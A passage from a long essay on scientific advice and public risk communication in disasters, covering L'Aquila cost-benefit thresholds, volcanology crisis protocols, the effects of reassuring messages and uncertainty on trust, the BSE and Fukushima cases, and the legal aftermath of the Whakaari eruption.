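van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2009), in *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions*, carried the method over from volcanoes to earthquakes, because decision-makers found bare earthquake probabilities hard to digest. In 2010 they published a study that applied it to L'Aquila. Zechar, Wiemer and colleagues, in *Predictability experiments of earthquakes in Italy*, a talk that all three co-wrote, listed the inputs. The measure under test was to clear the city's weakest buildings, and the forecast covered three hours from 22:44 on 5 April, the night of the earthquake.

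They first estimated what an earthquake of about the size that struck would do. Their most probable figure was 430 deaths, within a range of 297 to 596, and the real toll was 309. They then used the tremors since January, and a standard formula for how often one earthquake sets off a larger one, to calculate the probability of such losses. To set the probability above which evacuation would be worthwhile, they assumed a cost of €500 per evacuated person per day and a value of €1 million per life saved. The calculated probability was below that threshold, so by their calculation evacuation was not worthwhile.

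For one person, the rule is that a day's evacuation is worth its cost if it removes a risk of death greater than 500 / 1,000,000, or 1 in 2,000. Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, calculated that just before the L'Aquila earthquake, standard models gave a daily probability of 0.005% to 0.01% for an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more. At 0.01%, even a person certain to die in such an earthquake would face a risk of only 1 in 10,000 that day, so no building in L'Aquila was weak enough to justify an evacuation.

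Standard forecasts hold the b-value of the Gutenberg–Richter relation constant, but around L'Aquila it had dropped from about 1.0 to 0.66 in the last week, which means a larger share of the tremors were strong. When Gulia, Wiemer and colleagues let b vary in the forecast, the daily probability rose to about 0.45%, roughly fifty times the standard figure.

The table gives the share of a building's occupants that the earthquake would have to kill for evacuation to be worth the money, valuing each life at €1 million and counting only an earthquake of this size.

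| Daily probability | Evacuation at €500 per person | Evacuation at €50 per person |
|---|---|---|
| **0.01% (constant b)** | More than everyone | 50% |
| **0.45% (changing b)** | 11% | 1.1% |

Choosing a row means deciding which model to trust, which is a scientific question. Choosing a column depends on what an evacuation costs and how much of that cost the public should bear, which seismologists cannot settle. Either choice can reverse the decision. Gulia and colleagues found that, with the higher probability, evacuating people from the most fragile houses became worthwhile three days before the earthquake, assuming that evacuation cost $50 per person per day and a life was valued at $1 million.

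This doesn't show that officials should have evacuated. Gulia and colleagues knew which tremors had ended in disaster, and they say the model needs testing against many sequences, including ones that did not. Even by their estimate, there was a more than 99% chance that no such earthquake would happen that day.

There were also cheaper options than evacuation. Zechar and colleagues drew thresholds for precautions costing €10 or €5 per person, which is closer to the cost of a night in a car. Douglas and Azarbakht collected cheaper measures that Gordon Woo had proposed for northern Italy after its destructive earthquakes in 2012. Sending extra soldiers and firefighters would cost €5,000 and might save €1 million, giving a threshold of 0.5%. The threshold was 0.2% for restocking emergency supplies and 0.1% for emptying a petrochemical plant. Douglas and Azarbakht's own maps of Europe suggest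 that short-term forecasts in the moderately and highly active parts of the Mediterranean can justify measures costing less than 1% of the loss they prevent. An adviser who considers only evacuation will too often conclude that nothing should be done.

### What the international commission recommended

When it reported in 2011, the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting knew of no formal method for turning earthquake probabilities into protective actions. It asked Italy's Department of Civil Protection to create an independent panel of experts that would meet in quiet times as well as in emergencies. The panel would interpret the forecasts and assess predictions from outsiders, as Giampaolo Giuliani's radon forecasts had needed in 2009. The commission also wanted protocols, written in advance, that matched a range of actions to the probabilities that would trigger them, with cost-benefit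 analysis to justify the thresholds where possible. (Marzocchi was a member, so its support for thresholds is not independent of his work on volcanoes.)

Under this plan the panel reports directly to the head of the department. In 2009 that was Guido Bertolaso, who had planned the reassuring meeting and also appointed the international commission. A panel in that position can give sound advice, but its client can still misuse it. The commission also proposed that the department publish probabilities continuously, including when they are low, and this is the better safeguard. An official will find it harder to turn "unlikely" into "no danger" if residents can look up this week's probability and last week's.

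California already had a partial model. Its council of earthquake experts sorts the three-day probability of a major earthquake into four levels: 0.1–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. In the nearly twenty years up to 2011, the probability reached the 5–25% level only twice and never reached the top level.

On 24 March 2009, a week before the meeting in L'Aquila, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck close to the southern end of the San Andreas fault amid a swarm of smaller ones. California's earthquake advisory council met by telephone three and a half hours later. It told the state's emergency agency that the chance of a major earthquake might have risen to between 1% and 5% over the next several days and would then fall quickly. No larger earthquake followed. The Californian experts faced much the same uncertainty as the Italian ones, but they gave the agency a probability range and a time period.

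The system still had faults. The advice took a full day to reach the agency's field offices, and the council mostly used generic or informal estimates instead of tested models. The state had issued a public advisory after a magnitude 4.1 earthquake in the same area in 2001, but not after the larger one in 2009. More than a decade after the commission reported, Azarbakht and Douglas (2022) still found no comprehensive framework in the technical literature for making decisions from short-term earthquake forecasts.

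### The volcanologists' rules

Volcanologists had guidelines for their conduct in emergencies ten years before L'Aquila. *Professional conduct of scientists during volcanic crises* (Newhall, Aramaki and colleagues, 1999) set them out for the International Association of Volcanology and Chemistry of the Earth's Interior (IAVCEI), the field's main international body, which describes them as voluntary. Most of the text covers how scientists should treat one another, because quarrels between them had damaged earlier responses.

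Newhall and colleagues are more flexible than a strict split between advice and decisions would allow. They tell scientists to ask officials in advance whether they want only facts and forecasts or also suggestions for protective measures, and they accept either request. They are wary of officials who want scientists to choose and order the measures, because scientists may then have to "judge social issues far beyond their usual training" or take on the officials' legal and political liability. They also want political leaders to discuss with citizens, before an evacuation, how much risk people will accept. Where tolerance is low, scientists will have to warn earlier and raise more false alarms, as the cost-loss rule also implies.

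They recommend that the scientific team give the public a single message through one or two spokespeople, who pass questions about policy to officials. Scientists and officials should agree beforehand who will announce what. The team should put warnings in writing and check that officials have understood them. It should give probabilities instead of using words such as "soon" or "low risk", which people interpret differently. Franco Barberi, one of the eleven committee members, chaired the L'Aquila meeting a decade later, where the experts gave their estimate only in words.

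A team can speak with a single voice even when its members disagree. Each member estimates the probability of every possible outcome, the team combines the figures, and everyone commits to supporting the result. If a serious disagreement remains, a neutral leader can explain it in public. A visiting scientist who can't accept the team's view should first ask the team to acknowledge the dissent and let the scientist present it alongside the official assessment. If the team refuses, the scientist has to weigh the public benefit of speaking out against the damage to everyone's credibility, giving public safety the highest priority.

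Two volcanologists, Dennis Geist and Michael Garcia, objected in the same journal that the committee treated outside researchers as a burden and gave no specific examples to support its rules. They accepted that contradictory statements confuse officials, but argued that the differences may be legitimate and that outsiders should join the team's discussions. The committee replied that a crisis team should draw on everyone willing and able to help. The two sides disagreed less than the tone of their letters suggests, but the objection matters wherever one organisation controls access to the evidence, because an appeal for a single voice can then silence the people most likely to notice a mistake.

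IAVCEI began revising the guidelines in 2013. In an email to fellow volcanologists, *Document by the IAVCEI Task Group on Crisis Protocols*, Giordano wrote that the task group broadened the guidelines' scope because of the L'Aquila trial. The 2016 guidelines cover roles and responsibilities more widely. The 1999 committee had mentioned liability only briefly, but the new text lists it among the opening matters for discussion, along with how far scientists should take part in the process leading to official decisions and how others may judge their contribution afterwards.

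### New Zealand's standing panels

In New Zealand, scientists belong to advisory panels before an emergency happens. According to the National Emergency Management Agency's *Science Advice Panels*, there are panels for earthquakes, volcanoes and space weather, and the agency is setting up another for severe weather. The director of civil defence convenes the panels, and an agency official chairs all four. The members come mostly from universities, research institutes and public agencies.

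The National Emergency Management Agency's *New Zealand Volcanic Science Advisory Panel (NZVSAP) Terms of Reference* (2023) give the chair to a scientific body during a response. The agency chairs the panel in quiet times, when the work is planning. When volcanic activity calls for a response, GNS Science takes over as chair and the agency takes part as a member. GNS Science is the geological institute that runs the monitoring network and has a legal duty to advise on natural hazards. At L'Aquila, by contrast, the department called the meeting and set its purpose.

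The panel decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by majority vote, with a casting vote for the chair. This is quick, but it can discard information the decision-maker needs. Suppose three members put the chance of an eruption at 1% and two put it at 20%. A majority vote would give 1%, but an official whose threshold for acting is 5% would want to know that two of the five experts put the chance well above that. The 1999 method keeps the dissent in the result by combining everyone's figures. Members must follow IAVCEI's guidelines on roles and responsibilities, but the panel's own terms contain no procedure for reporting a minority view.

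The terms also don't name a spokesperson. One of the panel's stated aims is to support consistent public messages, but this doesn't specify whether the chair, the agency or somebody else would speak to the media. The panel's separate operating procedure may settle this. If it doesn't, the panel, like the L'Aquila meeting, has no designated spokesperson.

### How alert levels blur the line

Many authorities summarise a hazard with an alert level on a fixed scale. Suppose scientists raise a volcano from level 1 to level 2 because it is giving off more gas, and the park authority closes the summit path whenever a volcano reaches level 2. Level 2 then means both that the volcano is restless and that people must keep out. By raising the level, the scientists have closed the path, although nobody asked them what the closure would cost the guides and hotels.

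If raising a volcano's alert level closes a path, a scientist who thinks the gas merits level 2 but that the path is safe enough may be tempted to leave the level at 1. Another, worried about the walkers, may raise it on thin evidence. People who rely on the level can then no longer tell what the volcano is doing. Newhall and colleagues describe something close to this at real volcanoes, where teams kept an alert high after the danger had probably passed, partly to play safe and partly because they feared that changing the level would make them look unreliable.

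California avoided the problem by defining its levels only as ranges of probability, but recipients responded differently to the same level. Japan did the opposite for the large earthquake it expected in the Tokai region. The international commission described the system in 2011 as having three stages, determined mainly by how many instruments detected unusual strain in the rock. Each stage had specified actions for traffic, shops, offices and schools, and the prime minister announced the final warning. People knew what to do at each stage, but the instrument readings almost determined decisions such as whether to close schools.

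Japan's approach is defensible if elected officials have chosen which action follows each stage, because they have then made the value judgment in advance and in public. Problems arise when the link between stage and action develops out of habit. A workable arrangement is for scientists to set the level and for officials to control a published list of what happens at each level. Officials who think a closure would do too much harm can then change the list, so they have no reason to press the scientists to lower the level.

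### Can the two jobs really be separated?

Critics of this separation argue that the probability itself contains value judgments, because somebody has to choose which event to forecast, over what area and period, and with which model. At L'Aquila, the choice between a constant and a changing b-value altered the estimated probability fiftyfold. Withholding the newer model because nobody has tested it makes a false alarm less likely but a missed disaster more likely. Deciding whether evidence is good enough therefore depends partly on the consequences of a mistake, a problem philosophers of science call inductive risk.

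Advisers can report both 0.01% and 0.45% without declaring either model correct. They can explain that the second figure comes from an untested method and leave the decision-maker to judge which mistake would be worse. The international commission likewise wanted forecasts to convey what scientists don't know as well as the randomness of earthquakes. Reporting both figures only partly solves the problem, because advisers still have to judge which models to mention. They can write down that judgment so that others can challenge it.

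Officials object on more practical grounds. They ask "is it safe?", and a probability seems to them an evasive answer. They are also often reluctant to say what a life is worth, a figure that Zechar and colleagues call controversial "but unavoidable". Any decision implies a figure, so an official who refuses to state one leaves others to work it out afterwards.

Advisers shouldn't answer "yes" or "no" to "is it safe?", because either answer implies a judgment about how much danger is acceptable. Newhall and colleagues suggest telling officials that zero risk is unrealistic, since it would mean keeping everyone away from every potentially active volcano forever. It also helps to agree on a threshold in advance, because officials can then ask whether the danger has passed it, and a scientist can answer that without deciding for the town. If no threshold exists, the adviser can still say, "If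 you would evacuate at 1%, we are not there; if you would evacuate at 0.1%, we are."

In their study of L'Aquila, Scolobig and colleagues describe the "co-production" of scientific advice and decisions, which makes the two hard to separate. Scientists and officials shape each other's work from the start. Volcanologists can't choose a useful forecast period until they know how long an evacuation takes, and officials can't list their options until someone tells them what kind of eruption to expect. Strict separation can also do harm. At L'Aquila, the department asked about the tremors, and the weak houses dropped out of the discussion.

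This is a strong argument against advisers and officials working in isolation, but a weak one against giving them separate responsibilities. Well before an emergency, they can work out together which events to forecast, which actions are possible and how long each takes. The international commission suggested a working group of seismologists, social scientists and the relevant agencies for a similar purpose. Once the emergency starts, the advisers should sign the probability estimate, and the officials should sign the threshold and the order to act.

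## What reassuring messages do to behaviour and trust

At L'Aquila, judges had to rely on relatives' memories to decide whether one television interview had kept people indoors. Researchers have better evidence from larger groups, much of it from the Covid-19 pandemic. They study what people do in the hours and days after a calming message and whether people believe the same source next time, two effects that are easy to confuse. An official who plays down a danger may keep a town calm for a week but lead people to ignore the next warning.

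### What people do after a calming message

Reassurance can change what people do within minutes. On 11 September 2001, after an aircraft hit the north tower of the World Trade Center, people in the south tower heard a loudspeaker announcement that their building was secure and they could return to their offices. A second aircraft hit the south tower about three minutes later. The US commission that investigated the attacks found that some people had gone back or stayed because of the announcement. The message was disastrous, but it is hard to call it false reassurance, because debris was falling outside and nobody in the building knew a second aircraft was coming.

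That episode can't show how many people would have stayed anyway. To find out, researchers need to compare the people who heard the reassurance with similar people who heard something different. The early pandemic produced two such comparisons.

In early 2020, Sean Hannity and Tucker Carlson hosted the two most-watched cable news programmes in the US, with about four million viewers each. The programmes ran back to back on Fox News and had been very similar in their coverage the year before, but they covered the coronavirus differently. Carlson warned from late January that it was a serious threat. Hannity barely mentioned it for most of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of exploiting it, until he changed his position in mid-March.

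Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Opinions as Facts*, used this split to measure the effect on viewers. They surveyed 1,045 Fox viewers aged 55 or older and asked when they first took precautions, such as washing their hands more or avoiding large events. Hannity's viewers started four to five days later than viewers of other Fox programmes, and Carlson's started three to four days earlier. But people who didn't want to worry may have preferred Hannity in the first place.

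To get round this problem, the researchers compared deaths across US counties. They needed to predict Hannity viewing from something unrelated to people's views on the virus, so they used general viewing habits. More people end up watching him in areas where many televisions are on during his time slot and Fox is popular all evening. The researchers measured the first habit only among households watching other channels, and the second only outside the two hosts' hours, so that Hannity's own appeal did not affect the prediction. Economists call a predictor like this an *instrumental variable*. The method is valid only if the predictor affects deaths through viewing and in no other way.

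By this method, a county whose audience leaned towards Hannity one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) more than average had 26% more Covid-19 deaths by 28 March. A plain regression, which adjusts only for measured differences between counties, gave 4%. Both estimates are positive, but they differ so much that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The timing supports the claim that the broadcasts caused the difference. The gap between the two programmes' coverage was widest in mid-February. The gap in viewers' precautions peaked about two weeks later, followed by the gap in cases after another two weeks and the gap in deaths two weeks after that. A permanent difference between the two audiences would not explain these successive peaks.

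Because Carlson raised the alarm unusually early, the study measures the difference between the effects of a reassuring host and an alarming one, and can't show how much of it was due to Hannity. It is also unclear whether Hannity's reassurance was false throughout February, when Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, was among those suggesting that the country would probably contain the virus.

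In Brazil the reassurance came from President Jair Bolsonaro. On 15 March 2020 he ignored health advice and joined street demonstrations, where he took selfies and bumped fists with supporters. On 24 March, in an address that every television and radio station had to carry, he said the country should return to normal and that Covid-19 would be a "little flu" for him. *More than Words* (Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata, 2021) tracked about 60 million mobile phones in 3,975 municipalities and measured the share that stayed within 450 metres of home each day.

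Everyone in Brazil could hear the president, so the researchers had no unexposed region to use as a comparison. They divided the municipalities within each state, because state governments set most of the restrictions, according to whether Bolsonaro's share of the 2018 vote was above or below the state's median. Before the two events, both groups followed similar trends. Afterwards, the share of phones staying near home fell by about 1.1 percentage points in the pro-Bolsonaro places relative to the others, and the gap lasted at least a week. The effect was small, since the average share over the whole period was 37%. In-person card spending also rose in the pro-Bolsonaro places. Bolsonaro's other official addresses, in which he did not attack social distancing, had no such effect, which suggests that people were reacting to what he said and not merely to seeing him.

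Ajzenman and colleagues point out that they could measure only the difference between the two groups. If Bolsonaro's opponents reacted by staying at home more, the same gap would have appeared even if his supporters had not gone out more. Using an epidemic model, the researchers estimate that new infections across the country were 9.2% higher ten days after such an event, but they assume that his opponents did not react.

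Both studies concern partisan figures speaking to loyal followers, and a scientist who makes one statement to a mixed public might have more or less influence. The studies also help explain why courts find causation so difficult. A change in the movements of one phone in a hundred is clear evidence that a message changed behaviour, but nobody can tell which owners would otherwise have stayed at home.

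### Whether people believe the next message

Officials often leave caveats out of calming messages because they expect caveats to make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Some participants read a bare figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others read the figure with a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or with a sentence saying it could be somewhat higher or lower.

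The range barely affected trust in the people who produced the figure (d = −0.03), while the vague sentence lowered it a little (d = −0.21). The measure d is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Trust in the number itself fell by 0.15 with the range and by 0.55 with the vague sentence. Some fall is reasonable, because readers had just learned that the number was less exact than it looked.

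The researchers repeated the test on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Adding a range to the rate (3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%") did not affect their trust in the figure or in the statisticians. But readers don't have to make an urgent decision based on an unemployment figure, and people deciding whether to leave their homes may react differently.

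A larger study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023), used a more frightening subject. In spring 2020, the researchers told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% did not significantly lower trust in the source, while a vague caveat lowered it slightly. In a second study of 2,309 people in the UK, trust in the source held up even when the figure was a forecast of next week's deaths. No form of stated uncertainty increased trust, so officials should not expect candour alone to do so.

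Reviews that pool many experiments also find that communicating uncertainty has little effect on trust. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust in the source; 23 of the 28 had found none individually. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) reviewed 43 articles and found that admitting gaps in knowledge slightly raised a source's credibility (d = 0.09), while reporting disagreement among experts slightly lowered it (d = −0.12). This gives some support to the volcanologists who ask crisis teams for a single public message, although the loss of credibility from disclosing a disagreement is small.

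An average effect near zero can hide opposite reactions. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) propose in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that a caveat reduces trust more when the evidence agrees with what the reader already believes. If so, people who already think they are safe would lose the most trust when a calming message includes a caveat.

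These experiments mostly measured trust before anyone knew whether the statement was right. The case for stating uncertainty is stronger once events contradict the official. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 people in the UK to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid-19 vaccine. They ran the trial in November 2020, before officials had publicised how well the real vaccines worked. One group heard that the vaccine was 60% effective. The other heard that it was 50% to 70% effective, and why nobody could be more precise. Everyone then read that better research put the figure nearer 40%.

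The researchers had expected the cautious announcement to reduce trust at first, but the two groups began equally trusting and equally willing to take the vaccine. After the bad news, both measures fell in both groups, and they fell further among people who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34 for each). The cautious announcement did less damage even though it was also wrong, since 40% is below its range of 50% to 70%.

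The trial was small and used a hypothetical scenario, and its participants were mostly young women who already had little trust in the government. The two announcements also differed in wording as well as in the range. The cautious speaker used words such as "hopefully" and the confident one did not, so the trial can't show which difference protected the speaker.

*When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to false reassurance. Its 800 participants read a statement in which an invented health authority said there was no link between a new vaccine and heart inflammation, and later learned that there was one. According to Undark's interview with Dries, *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), one version of the statement had no caveat, one had an unexplained caveat, and two explained the uncertainty, either by the small number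 of people vaccinated so far or by the difficulty of tracking patients. Trust fell less after the reversal when the authority had admitted uncertainty at the start, and explaining the uncertainty did no apparent harm.

The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of those people felt that important information had been missing. But people who already distrust vaccines may blame officials for doubts that began elsewhere.

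### Mad cow disease

The British government reassured the public for years that beef was safe, then reversed its position after new evidence emerged. Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. In 1989 a scientific working party under Sir Richard Southwood advised the government that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this was wrong. In *Scientists’ Communication on Disaster Sciences*, Oki, Koketsu and colleagues (2011) compare this with L'Aquila. They write that the experts mentioned the danger without stressing it, and that the government then campaigned on the safety of British beef.

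The campaign continued as the evidence changed. In May 1990 vets found a similar disease in a pet cat, which suggested that BSE might pass to other species, perhaps through food. That month the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. On 20 March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably infected people, and within a week the European Union had banned exports of British beef. The human form, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, killed 178 people in the UK.

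A public inquiry into BSE, chaired by Lord Phillips, reported in October 2000. It concluded that the government had not lied, because ministers and officials sincerely believed that the risk to people was remote. They had been preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction, and the inquiry called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. It found that the public felt betrayed in 1996 and had less confidence in official statements about risk as a result. It also criticised officials for repeatedly citing the Southwood report as if it had settled the question, when the report was a provisional opinion based on thin evidence.

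For anyone handling an incident, the inquiry's most useful finding is that enforcement of the safeguards became less rigorous because people widely believed BSE did not threaten them. The government had taken sensible precautions, including a 1989 ban on human food containing the cattle organs most likely to carry the infection, but reassurance meant for shoppers had also reached the slaughterhouse workers who applied these precautions.

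Nobody can measure how much the reversal reduced trust, because there is no way to observe what would have happened if Britain had given franker advice. Other disputes over food and science in the same decade probably contributed to the loss. The inquiry's account matches what Dries and colleagues found on a small scale. It also describes the effect of repeating the same assurance for seven years, which no online trial can test.

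### Do people panic?

Enrico Quarantelli, who helped to found the Disaster Research Center in the US, spent decades studying survivors of fires, floods and explosions, and found that blind flight, in which people abandon everyone else to save themselves, was rare. People sensibly run from burning buildings, but they usually bring their families or colleagues with them. These findings are evidence against the usual official defence of reassurance, that the truth would cause panic, which sociologists have been testing since the 1950s.

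Later disasters fit this pattern. NIST, the US standards agency that investigated the World Trade Center attacks, estimated that about 87% of the people in the towers got out, including more than 99% of those below the floors the aircraft hit. A stampede on the stairs would have made that impossible. After the London bombings of 2005, the psychologist John Drury and his colleagues collected accounts from survivors trapped underground in the dark and found many more reports of strangers helping each other than of selfish behaviour.

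Survivors' accounts have a weakness, since few people volunteer that they pushed someone aside. Panic sometimes happens, and Quarantelli thought it most likely when people believe they may be trapped and their way out is closing. This gives officials a reason to include an escape route in a warning, but it doesn't justify withholding the warning.

Officials often worry less about panic than about people taking precautions that the officials consider excessive. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, the company and the regulators contradicted each other for two days. The state governor then advised pregnant women and small children within five miles, roughly 3,400 people, to leave. According to estimates from later surveys, about 144,000 people left. Most drove to stay with relatives. It would be odd to call that panic, but most of them spent money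 and effort on leaving when the advice did not cover them.

The sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess have argued that officials' fear of public panic causes much of the harm, because it leads them to withhold what people need to know. The law can also discourage officials from giving warnings. CRASSH's *A few lessons for the coronavirus outbreak from L'Aquila* (2020) points out that Italy's penal code punishes people who raise a false alarm, while negligent reassurance did not even have a name. Antonello Ciccozzi, the anthropologist who testified at the L'Aquila trial, coined the term *rassicurazionismo*, or "reassurism", for it.

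### What alarm costs

Although the evidence is against false reassurance, warnings can also do harm. An authority that acts on low probabilities, as the cost-loss rule often requires, will raise many false alarms, and each may make people slower to act on the next warning (the "cry wolf" effect).

The best-known evidence comes from American tornadoes. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared places by their *false-alarm ratio*, the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. Nationally, this was about three in four. Using tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%, depending on how they set up the analysis. They adjusted for tornado strength, housing and time of day, but places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that affect deaths.

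Studies of individual decisions have found weaker effects. In 1996, officials in South Carolina ordered people to leave the coast for two hurricanes, both of which came ashore elsewhere. The geographers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the first false alarm had little influence on whether residents left for the second hurricane. The psychologists Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) asked volunteers to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost improved both their compliance and decisions.

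Probabilities may help because a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of frost has not raised a false alarm if the night stays mild. Stated uncertainty protected the speaker in the same way in the trial by Batteux and colleagues, but here the speaker is giving a warning.

Protective actions can also cause deaths. As the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan failed in March 2011, the government widened the evacuation zone from 3 km to 20 km in less than a day. Hospitals and nursing homes had no plan for moving frail patients that far. Buses carried bedridden people from Futaba Hospital and a nearby care home for hours without medical staff, and around 50 of them died during the evacuation or soon after.

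Shuhei Nomura and colleagues (2013) followed residents of five nursing homes in Minamisoma and found that their death rate after the evacuation was 2.7 times what it had been before. The rate varied greatly between homes, and the distance travelled did not explain the variation. Care before and during the move seems to have mattered more. Michio Murakami and colleagues (2015) later estimated that the rushed evacuation shortened the lives of these residents and their staff more than staying would have, even at a radiation dose of 100 millisieverts, well above what the government was prepared to accept. They estimated that a carefully prepared evacuation would have shortened their lives very little.

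Local authorities in Fukushima prefecture have attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, such as displacement and interrupted medical care. That is more than the earthquake and tsunami killed there directly. The United Nations committee on radiation has found no harm to residents' health that it can attribute directly to radiation. This is partly because many people left, so it doesn't follow that the government should have evacuated nobody. But the deaths suggest that telling the nursing homes to stay put until proper transport arrived would have been correct reassurance, and would probably have saved lives.

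A warning can also do harm by leaving out a number. In October 1995 the British drug safety committee announced that some contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The risk had risen from about one woman in 7,000 a year to two. Many women stopped taking the pill, and researchers later linked the announcement to about 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. Giving the absolute numbers would have made the announcement much calmer and more accurate.

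### Statements after an AI failure

Few experiments have tested how people react to what a company or government says after an AI failure, and the better-known ones predate 2025. Raji Srinivasan and Gülen Sarial-Abi (2021) found that consumers judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm had made a harmful error than when a person had. Chiara Longoni and colleagues (2023) found that people who read about an AI error in one government's services expected AI to fail elsewhere too, and generalised more readily than people who read about the same error by a human official. A developer's failure may therefore damage trust in its competitors.

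Neither study tested a calming statement that later proved wrong, which is the situation that matters most in an unfolding incident. Anthropic came close to that situation in 2026, when it had to withdraw its first, milder judgment of its own incidents. A trial like the one by Dries and colleagues, with a developer in place of the health authority, would be cheap to run. Until somebody runs one, the vaccine trials are the nearest evidence. Their results may be too favourable to apply to a developer, because a company that caused the danger has a motive to play it down, unlike a health authority.

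### What makes a calming message sound

Suppose a hospital's AI dosing tool has given one patient an overdose. Staff have since checked a random sample of 4,000 of its 9,000 prescriptions and found no other wrong dose. A spokesperson might truthfully say, "We have no evidence that anyone else was affected," but that doesn't tell patients how many prescriptions staff have checked.

A short calculation shows how much comfort the checks can support. If a fraction p of prescriptions were wrong, the chance of finding none in n random checks would be

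(1 − p)ⁿ

If a share p of prescriptions has the wrong dose, the chance that n checks find no errors falls to 5% when p is approximately 3/n. By that threshold, 4,000 checks without an error are consistent with a p as high as 3/4,000, or about one prescription in 1,300. There could therefore be up to about four wrong doses among the 5,000 prescriptions that nobody has examined. If the staff had checked only 30 and found no errors, the spokesperson's statement would still have been true, but one prescription in ten could have been wrong.

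A sound version would be: "We have checked 4,000 of 9,000 prescriptions, chosen at random, and found no more wrong doses. There could still be a few among the other 5,000, which we will finish checking by Thursday. If we find one, we will switch the tool off. A pharmacist is confirming every dose until we finish checking, and anyone who feels unwell should call the ward."

This message is still calming, and it gives patients four things that the spokesperson's sentence lacked, including a statement of the evidence, so that other people can judge it. *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (Schneider et al., 2022) reports three experiments with 6,489 people, in which people reacted more strongly to a sign that evidence was weak than to a sign that it was strong. A message that reported weak evidence, such as 30 checks, would reassure patients less,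 as it should.

It also gives the limits of that evidence as a number. A vague caveat such as "we cannot rule out further cases" would reduce trust and give people little information.

A stated trigger commits the hospital in advance to what would change its judgment. The British government made no such commitment about beef, so when the cat fell ill, there was no published test to hold ministers to. A trigger also makes a later reversal look like part of the plan. The vaccine trials suggest that this should protect trust, although none tested a trigger directly.

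Finally, a good message tells people what to do in the meantime. Patients who find a one-in-1,300 chance unacceptable can ask a pharmacist about their own dose without waiting for the hospital to agree. At L'Aquila, the equivalent advice would have been to keep going outside after a strong tremor. Hugging Face came close to this standard when it disclosed the July 2026 break-in, because it admitted what it did not yet know and told users how to protect themselves.

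## How courts have judged warning agencies and officials

A court judging a disaster warning usually works through the three parts of a negligence claim: duty, breach and causation. The claim must succeed on all three, so a court that finds no duty may never examine whether the warning was adequate. This happened in New Zealand after a volcanic eruption killed 22 people. In Japan, two courts disagreed about whether leaving the alert level unchanged at another volcano was a breach. Chilean judges awarded compensation for a reassuring remark on the radio, and a Spanish judge is still investigating who should have warned Valencia about the 2024 floods.

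### Duty: the eruption of Whakaari

Whakaari, also called White Island, is an active volcano 48 km off the coast of New Zealand. For about thirty years, tour companies led visitors across its crater floor. It erupted on the afternoon of 9 December 2019 with 47 people on the island. Twenty-two of them died, and the other 25 were seriously injured.

GNS Science, the institute that monitors the country's volcanoes, had raised the alert level three weeks earlier, from 1 to 2 on a scale that runs to 5. *Whakaari Management Ltd v WorkSafe New Zealand* (Moore, 2025), a High Court judgment, describes what GNS said next. Its bulletin on 18 November warned that the volcano might be entering a period when eruptions were more likely than normal and could come with little or no warning. On the same day, a GNS volcanologist told Radio New Zealand that tour groups could still visit. A GNS volcanologist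 also told a duty officer at the national emergency agency that there was "no higher risk for people visiting the Island", and the officer advised that nobody needed to act. On 3 December, GNS wrote that the jets of mud behind the crater lake did not pose a direct hazard to visitors.

GNS was more cautious with its own staff. Its scientists needed special approval to enter a zone it had mapped around the crater lake. The zone extended 220 metres from the crater rim on 30 September and 520 metres by early December.

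The bulletins did not clearly give false reassurance, because the remark about mud jets applied only to the jets and each bulletin also warned of sudden eruptions. The phrase "no higher risk" is much harder to defend, because GNS had just raised the alert level and its staff exclusion zone had more than doubled that season. No court ever ruled on whether GNS had misled anyone.

New Zealand's state accident scheme bars most lawsuits over injuries, so a prosecution was the main way to bring the disaster before a court. WorkSafe, the workplace safety regulator, prosecuted 13 defendants under the Health and Safety at Work Act, including tour companies, the family company that leased the island, its three directors, GNS and the emergency agency. The Act requires an organisation to ensure that its work does not put other people at risk. WorkSafe argued that this duty covered the emergency agency's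 work on volcanic hazards.

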